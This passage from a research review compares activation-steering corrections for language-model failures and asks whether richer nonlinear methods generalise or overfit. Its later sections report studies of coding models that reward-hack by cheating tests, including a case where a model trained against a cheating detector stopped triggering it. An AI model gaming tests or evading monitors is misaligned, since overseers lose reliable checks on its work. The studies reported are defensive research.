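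The step size depends on the state's alignment with the difference-of-means direction, so a state that already points in the healthy direction moves less. COBRAS can also reduce the correction on unfamiliar inputs. It gives each prompt a support score based on how close it is to the fitted examples, then compares that score with those of a reference set. In one setting, the most familiar 70% of reference prompts receive the full correction, and its strength then falls steadily to zero as prompts become less familiar. A prompt less familiar than 90% of the reference set would receive a third of the full correction.

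The table shows the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative, and the average toxicity of continuations on a scale from 0 to 1. These tests did not use the gate.

| Model | True and informative: unsteered | Plain vector | COBRAS | Toxicity: unsteered | Plain vector | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 37.9% | 40.3% | 0.255 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.9% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.096 |
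| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 61.0% | 68.1% | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 67.7% | 69.7% | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.114 |

COBRAS had the best average of eight steering methods in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, with helpfulness also among the tasks. The exception was toxicity in Falcon, where the plain vector removed more toxicity but raised perplexity from 15 to 76, while COBRAS left perplexity unchanged. Several of COBRAS's leads in the other 11 combinations were smaller than the variation between runs.

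Without the gate, COBRAS also seriously damaged other abilities. In Llama, fitting it on TruthfulQA reduced accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 48.7% to 1.3%, while the plain vector reduced it to 15.8%. With the gate, accuracy returned to 48.6%, because the gate nearly switched the correction off. At a similar setting, maths problems received an average of 7% of the full correction, and MMLU questions received none. Both tests put worked examples in the prompt, unlike TruthfulQA, so the gate may have been partly detecting the format.

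Factual questions from Natural Questions received about half the correction, and their accuracy fell slightly, from 67.1% to 65.6%. A more permissive gate lowered accuracy to 60.3%. COBRAS limited the harm on these unfamiliar inputs, but its gain in truthfulness did not extend to them.

### The bend or the starting point?

Following a curve could help because the direction is recomputed along the way, or only because the direction depends on the starting point. In the second case, one well-chosen step should be nearly as good as many. In Llama, one step raised the TruthfulQA score from 43.0% to 64.6%, and ten steps covering the same total distance raised it to 68.5%. Ten steps added only 0.4 points over one in Mistral and 1.5 in Falcon. A single step therefore provided 85 to 99% of the ten-step improvement. The extra 3.9 points in Llama may be real, but the single-step score varied by 2.4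 points between runs.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* also reports ablations that separate how the correction's direction and distance depend on the starting point. For Llama, the table compares these ablations with changes in the number of steps. The first row is without the gate, and the other two are with it.

| Part removed | Full method | Without that part |
|---|---|---|
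| Recomputing the direction at each of ten steps | 68.5% | 64.6% |
| Unequal weights on the examples | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| Smaller steps for well-aligned states, with the average step kept equal | 63.6% | 50.4% |

Weighting the examples equally does little harm, even though the resulting field points in nearly the same direction as the plain difference of means minus its component along the current state. The published settings help explain this, because the two proximity terms that make the weights depend on the current state can together favour one example over another by a factor of at most 2.7. Makarov found that the same kind of limit in the default routing of CHaRS made its push nearly constant.

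Adjusting the distance to suit the state mattered far more in Llama, mainly because it kept answers informative. Making the strength independent of alignment lowered the score by 6 to 7 points in Llama and Mistral but raised it from 68.4% to 71.2% in Qwen, although this test also changed the average strength.

A comparison that used the same nearest-neighbour gate for every method supports the same conclusion. In Llama, the plain vector scored 58.6%, SphericalSteer 61.7% and COBRAS 63.6%. SphericalSteer turns each state towards one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the state, so more than half of COBRAS's advantage over the plain vector did not require a field of varying directions.

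Raval and colleagues provide indirect evidence about Curveball. In Llama, they correlated how far Curveball pushed each state with that state's distance from its paired target. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, which Curveball steered better than the vector did. It was −0.42 for accepting correction, which Curveball steered worse, and close to zero for most of the open-ended traits. The pattern suggests that Curveball helps when it moves distant states further, though it rests on only eight behaviours. Raval and colleagues also found that separate clusters of states needed different straight directions, which would favour several local vectors as much as a curve.

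Moving each state by its own amount doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* tested two affine maps that do this, the covariance-matching map of Singh and colleagues and the coordinate-wise map AcT. On TruthfulQA in Llama, they scored 52.8% and 51.0%, below the plain vector's 61.0%. But the paper tuned the vector's strength for each model and ran the affine maps at their published settings, so the maps may have steered too weakly.

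A fairer test would record where COBRAS or Curveball moves each training state, fit an affine map to those starting and final states, and apply both corrections to new inputs. If the affine map did as well, the nonlinear method would be unnecessary at inference time. Omitting it would save considerable computation, because Curveball compares every new token with all the activations used to fit it, and COBRAS slowed text generation in Llama by 32%. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps reduced the COBRAS slowdown to 7% but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points.

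## Do richer corrections generalise, or do they fit the failure set?

A flexible correction can score well on the failure set either because it repairs what goes wrong in the model or because it has enough parameters to fit those particular examples. The table shows how many parameters a researcher has to estimate for each kind of correction at one layer with 4,096-dimensional hidden states.

| Correction | Numbers to estimate |
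|---|---|
| One vector | 4,096 |
| A slope and a shift for each coordinate | 8,192 |
| One vector with a learned strength, w · x + b | 8,193 |
| An affine edit that reads and writes four directions | 32,772 |
| 32 cluster centres for each of the two sets | 262,144 |
| A general affine map | 16,781,312 |

With 200 examples in each set, each coordinate of the difference-of-means vector is the difference between two averages of 200 values. If 32 clusters share the same 200 examples, each centre is an average of only about six. Unless the clusters are much tighter than the whole set, the sampling error of each centre is √32, or 5.7, times that of the full 200-example average. Methods that keep all their examples, such as COBRAS and Curveball, store more numbers as examples are added, and 200 examples per set require 1.6 million.

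These counts are only a rough guide to flexibility. Makarov found that a clustered map at its default settings behaves like a single vector, so most of its numbers have almost no effect. The counts also leave out choices such as the layer and the strength, which a researcher can fit to the test data by trying many options.

### What 200 examples leave open

LEACE and the covariance-matching map both need the covariance of the hidden states. Estimating it from 200 examples starts with subtracting their mean from each. The 200 differences add up to zero, so the last one follows from the other 199. They therefore span at most 199 directions, and the estimated covariance has rank at most 199. Along the other 3,897 directions, 95% of the space, the estimated variance is exactly zero, so whitening would have to divide by zero.

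Regularisation fills this gap with an assumption. One common form, shrinkage, replaces the estimate S with

(1 − λ)S + λsI,

where I is the identity matrix, s is the average variance per coordinate, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the true variance is 1 in every direction. Since the sample covers only 199 directions, the estimate puts all the variance there:

| λ | Average variance in the 199 covered directions | Variance in the other 3,897 |
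|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 19.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With λ = 0.05, whitening makes a movement in an uncovered direction look about 20 times as large as a movement of the same size in a covered one, although both are equally typical. Only λ = 1 removes the difference, but it ignores the measured covariance.

A general affine map is also underdetermined by the failure set. For each output coordinate, 200 pairs of examples give 200 equations with 4,097 unknowns. A researcher can choose among the solutions by penalising either large entries in W or differences between W and the identity matrix. Both maps can fit the failure set equally well, but if a new state has a component at right angles to all the variation in that set, the first map deletes the component and the second leaves it unchanged. The second is safer, but neither choice is based on evidence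 about how the component should be changed.

Using every token instead of one per example raises the rank of the estimated covariance. To measure how far their edits pushed the hidden states, Meek and colleagues estimated a covariance from the reasoning tokens in 42 long transcripts and shrank it by 5% towards a multiple of the identity. Changing the amount of shrinkage didn't affect their results, probably because they had far more tokens than dimensions. But tokens from the same transcript are similar, so they can't replace examples from new situations.

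Another solution is to estimate a smaller matrix. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses a separate covariance for each attention head to limit the side effects of steering. In a model with 4,096 coordinates and 32 heads, each head typically works with 128 numbers, so a few hundred examples can cover every direction. With 250 examples, the method preserved other abilities much better than ordinary steering, and the benefit levelled off at about 1,000. The examples could also come from a different kind of text than the test text.

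### Twenty-three methods in four new languages

The counts show where overfitting could occur, but only a test on new inputs can show whether it does. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest such test, a comparison of 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B using a set of tests called SteerScope. Each method had to make the model mention a given concept, whatever the user asked. For nearly all methods, the researchers used 500 concepts with 144 labelled responses each, half of which showed the concept.

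A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. For each method, the researchers chose the steering strength with the best overall score in English. They then used the same strength for instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and divided the average gain in those languages by the gain in English.

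Besides prompting and the difference of means, the table below includes four learned methods:

- A-PSR applies Heyman and Vandeputte's learned strengths at every layer.
- LoReFT makes affine edits within a few learned directions.
- HyperSteer uses a trained network to write a steering vector from a description of the concept.
- FLAS uses a trained network to move the state in several steps, recomputing the direction at each one.

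The pairs of numbers are changes in the 2B model's ratings, first in English and then in the other languages.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Share of overall gain kept, 2B | Share kept, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 / 1.09 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
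| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

In the 2B model, the difference of means and FLAS kept similar shares of their gains but failed in different ways. The difference of means added as much of the concept in the new languages as in English, but its damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled. FLAS lost over half of its effect on the concept. The difference of means adds the same vector whatever the text, while FLAS computes its push from the state, so its push may become weak or point the wrong way when the states differ from those in its training.

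The number of parameters doesn't predict which methods keep their gains. A-PSR has a vector and a strength function at every layer, yet in the 2B model it kept twice as large a share of its gains as the single vector did. This may be because A-PSR copies the effect of a written instruction, and instructions transferred well between languages.

The ranking also changed with the model. In the 9B model, the difference of means kept 0.88 of its gain, more than LoReFT or FLAS, and FLAS's effect on the concept fell only from 1.15 to 1.01. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for single-layer methods in both models. That is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but halfway through the larger one, so depth may explain part of the change.

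FLAS kept a small share of its large gain in English, but it still outperformed the difference of means in the new languages. Its overall gain there was 0.26 in the 2B model and 0.60 in the 9B model, compared with 0.10 and 0.30 for the difference of means. This advantage was smaller than in English.

Part of the advantage of learned methods also comes from training rather than flexibility. RePS steers along one direction, like the difference of means, but finds it by training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its overall gain in English was 2.9 times that of the difference of means in the 2B model and 2.5 times in the 9B model. A richer method that beats the difference of means might therefore still do worse than a better single vector.

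### Fewer examples

Yang and colleagues also rebuilt the corrections from 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples per concept. In the 9B model, HyperSteer and the difference of means kept a relatively large share of their full effect with only a few examples. A-PSR and FLAS needed more examples, as did ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights.

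In another test, they drew five different samples of 24 examples for each concept. The table shows the average overall gain and, for the 2B model, its standard deviation across samples. Prompting has no such variation because it doesn't use the examples. The last row is for a difference-of-means vector computed with randomly assigned labels.

| Method | Gain, 2B | Variation between samples, 2B | Gain, 9B |
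|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.79 | 0 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| FLAS | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| ODESteer | −0.003 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random labels | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The difference of means reaches its full effect with little data, but that effect is small. With 24 examples, A-PSR and LoReFT did far better in both models. This does not show that their extra parameters are harmless in small samples, because some methods had information beyond the examples. A-PSR learns from a written instruction that describes the concept, and HyperSteer starts from a network its developers had already trained.

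ODESteer did no better than random labels in practice. With all 144 examples, its gain in English rose only to 0.03 in the 2B model and 0.04 in the 9B model. Taking one step instead of ten worked at least as well, with gains of 0.03 and 0.05. ODESteer's classifier has a weight for each of 8,000 features, so it can separate 144 examples in many ways, most of which would not carry over to new text. But Yang and colleagues varied only its strength, so better settings may exist.

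### Prompting and side effects

Yang and colleagues averaged 11 measures of side effects, including relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. In either model, any steering method that made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did also caused more side effects. In the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points but worsened the 11 measures by an average of 12% of their range.

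Prompting is not necessarily the best choice for everyone, because some methods had stronger effects, though with more side effects. The average was also recalculated with a million random sets of weights for the 11 measures. When all sets of weights were equally likely, another method had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects than prompting in under 0.2% of draws. When a few measures received most of the weight, this share rose to 11% in the 2B model and 8% in the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a better method than prompting.

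FLAS had looked better in its developers' own tests. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that FLAS consistently beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 1.015 and 1.113 out of 2 in the same two models. Those scores are for concepts absent from its training, so FLAS can generalise to new concepts and still lose much of its effect in new languages. The only side effects AxBench measures are losses of relevance and fluency.

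### Adding a concept is not removing a failure

SteerScope provides only indirect evidence about corrections for failures such as sycophancy, because those corrections must also leave correct answers alone. A method that does nothing on unfamiliar text scores zero for adding a concept, but a correction should do nothing on inputs that don't trigger the failure.

Changing the language also changes the input but keeps the goal the same, so a vector for football still has to make the model mention football in Korean. A new kind of failure may need a different correction. For example, a vector built from cases where the model agrees with false claims may not stop it from flattering a user about their poem. Good results across languages therefore don't guarantee good results across failure types. The damage Yang and colleagues found is more directly relevant, because it shows that a steering strength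 chosen on familiar inputs can be too high on new ones.

### A simple vector that failed on new wording

A single vector can also generalise badly. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained one to give a language model a new skill, predicting the output of a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. They fitted the 2,048-entry vector by gradient descent on 48,000 examples, adding it to the last token of the prompt at one layer.

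For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on responses to unrelated prompts from another copy that had learned the task. The fine-tuned copy never saw the task itself. As a baseline, they fitted a linear formula to the original examples. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0.

| Test inputs | Steering vector | Fine-tuned copy | Linear formula |
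|---|---|---|---|
| New whole numbers | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The same numbers plus one half | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| The same numbers written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The vector and the fine-tuned copy were almost equally accurate on new numbers of the same kind. The vector lost most of its accuracy when the researchers added one half to each number. It did worse than guessing the average when they wrote the numbers as words, even though this changed only the wording of the task.

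A second task, counting letters in a list of words, gave a similar result. The best vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8% when the correct count was between 0 and 10, the range in its training data. For counts from 11 to 15, accuracy was 0% with the vector and 11.1% for a fine-tuned copy of the model.

Training the number-prediction vector produced a correction that worked in only one format. This was not overfitting from too many parameters and too few examples, since the vector had more than 20 training examples for each of its entries and scored the same on the final test as on the data used to choose its settings. More examples in that format would probably not have helped, but examples in several formats might have.

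A vector for a new skill may have more to encode than one that removes a failure. Dubiński and colleagues also optimised their vector, and an optimised vector can fit its training data more closely than a difference of means. But a difference of means can also overfit, as Aamir and Bin Adil's capitulation direction did.

### Failures absent from the fitting data

Researchers have rarely tested corrections on a type of failure missing from the failure set. Most of the closest tests use a single vector. Baez and colleagues found that sycophancy vectors transferred well between facts and opinions in Gemma but only partly in Llama.

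Reward-hacking corrections also transferred only partly from coding to ordinary-language tasks. Meek and colleagues built another vector from sentences in which the agent cited written rules against hacking. At a strength of 8, it reduced hacking on the coding tasks from 27% to 3%. On the ordinary-language tasks, it reduced hacking only from 42% to 27%, even at a newly tuned strength of 24.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) applied fairness vectors from one dataset to another. This reduced racial bias in most settings, but failed in one setting on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. The suspected reason is that the paired examples changed a person's race but not other features that correlate strongly with it. If so, the vector would miss part of the bias, and more examples of the same kind would not fix this.

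The most relevant test of a nonlinear correction involves a change in the model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a correction for a coding model before it had begun to cheat. They worked as follows:

1. Another language model wrote examples of cheating, of considering a cheat but rejecting it, and of solving the problem honestly.
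2. The researchers ran these texts through the original model, GPT-OSS-20B, and recorded its hidden states.
3. They trained a small network to summarise the sequence of states and to score each token for cheating.
4. They applied the unchanged network to a later version of the model, which had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.
5. Whenever the score rose above 0.5, they moved the hidden state along the gradient that lowers it.

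On 64 programming problems, detected cheating fell from 37.5% to zero. The model still solved all 12 problems it had solved honestly without steering, plus two more, but more of its responses ended without an answer. At stronger settings, the model gave more honest, successful answers with this correction than when steered with a linear probe or a difference of means.

The correction therefore worked on text and on a version of the model that the researchers had not used to build it. But the written examples covered the same three exploits that the later model used, so the kinds of cheating were not new. The sample is also small, and zero cases in 64 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. In a separate experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model to lower the detector's score, and by the end, known examples of cheating no longer triggered the original detector.

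New inputs are a test of damage as well as benefit, and COBRAS limited its damage on them only with a gate.

### A test that could separate repair from overfitting

These studies suggest what a more decisive experiment would need.

**Hold out whole categories of failure.** With the three exploits above, a researcher could fit each correction to two of them, test it on the third, and repeat this for every exploit. TruthfulQA's 38 categories would allow a larger test. New examples from the fitted categories are needed too, because the comparison between known and unknown categories is what identifies overfitting:

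| Advantage over one vector in known categories | Advantage in held-out categories | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The richer correction generalises better |
| Yes | No | It fits features of the known categories |
| No | No | The extra flexibility is unnecessary |

The number of categories matters as well as the number of questions. If two methods are equally good, each has a 1 in 32 chance of winning every category when there are five independent categories, and a 1 in 8 chance when there are only three.

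Each method needs the same number of tuning trials and the same choice of layers, because trying more settings raises the best score by luck alone. If all settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of 3 points, the best of five settings will look about 3.5 points better than it is, and the best of 50 about 6.7 points better. The researcher should choose all settings on the known categories and leave them unchanged for the final test.

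In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) followed this procedure with single vectors for seven behaviours in four models. Raj first chose a layer, then the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss on each of three exams within a fixed limit. The gains in the targeted behaviour were nearly the same on new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets. The limits on harm were harder to meet on new data. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed again for both behaviour and exams, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

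Part of the failure at the 1-point limit may be statistical noise, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. If a harmless vector changed 5% of 1,500 exam answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, the lower end would lie about 1.1 points below zero and the vector would fail. Testing a limit this strict requires a larger exam, which would narrow the interval.

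The researcher can compare methods at matched effect by setting each one's strength so that all of them remove the same share of failures in the known categories. The final test then shows which method removes more failures in the held-out category, and with what side effects. Matching the methods on the held-out category would amount to tuning on the test. If that category has plenty of examples, the researcher can also report results at every strength, as long as nobody uses them to pick a setting.

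**Evaluations should include random and constant controls.** A random vector of the same length as the real one shows what any push of that size does. Raj also used random directions that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real vector does. This is stricter, because two vectors of equal length can disrupt the model by very different amounts.

For a flexible method, the researcher should shuffle the labels and refit the whole correction. If the refitted correction still reduces failures, part of the method's effect does not depend on the difference between failing and healthy examples. It is also essential to compare the method with a single vector equal to the average shift it applies, a control missing from Makarov's study.

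**Evaluations should measure harm on ordinary inputs**, including requests that resemble the failure but need no correction, such as true claims when testing a sycophancy correction. They should also test abilities that weren't used to choose the settings, because Raj found that vectors that passed the three protected exams could still damage other abilities.

The whole experiment should then cover several models. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa, a method meant to make answers more factual by comparing a model's predictions at early and late layers. With DoLa, the original Llama 7B ranked the correct answer first on 32% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 26%. That share did not change for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and it fell from 44% to 39% for Qwen 2 72B.

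### Which studies come close

The table checks four studies against the five conditions.

| Study | Held-out failure category | Equal tuning | Matched effect | Random or constant control | Harm on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Makarov | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Text quality only |
| Meek and colleagues | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
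| Raj | Partly | One method only | Fixed limits on harm | Yes | Yes |

Yang and colleagues come closest on side effects, and their curves allow comparison at any common level of effect. But they tested only 5 strengths for FLAS, compared with 14 for the difference of means. They also shuffled the labels only for the difference of means, so their results don't show how a more flexible method would behave with meaningless labels.

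Makarov compared a clustered map with a single vector at matched toxicity, and the nearly constant map served as a partial control. But all the prompts came from one toxicity dataset, and some of the tuning used the test prompts.

Meek and colleagues applied their corrections to a new kind of task, but had to choose new strengths for it. Raj tested sycophancy vectors on other subject areas without changing the settings, and the effect kept its direction in 14 of 16 cases. That test did not include a richer correction to compare with the single vector.
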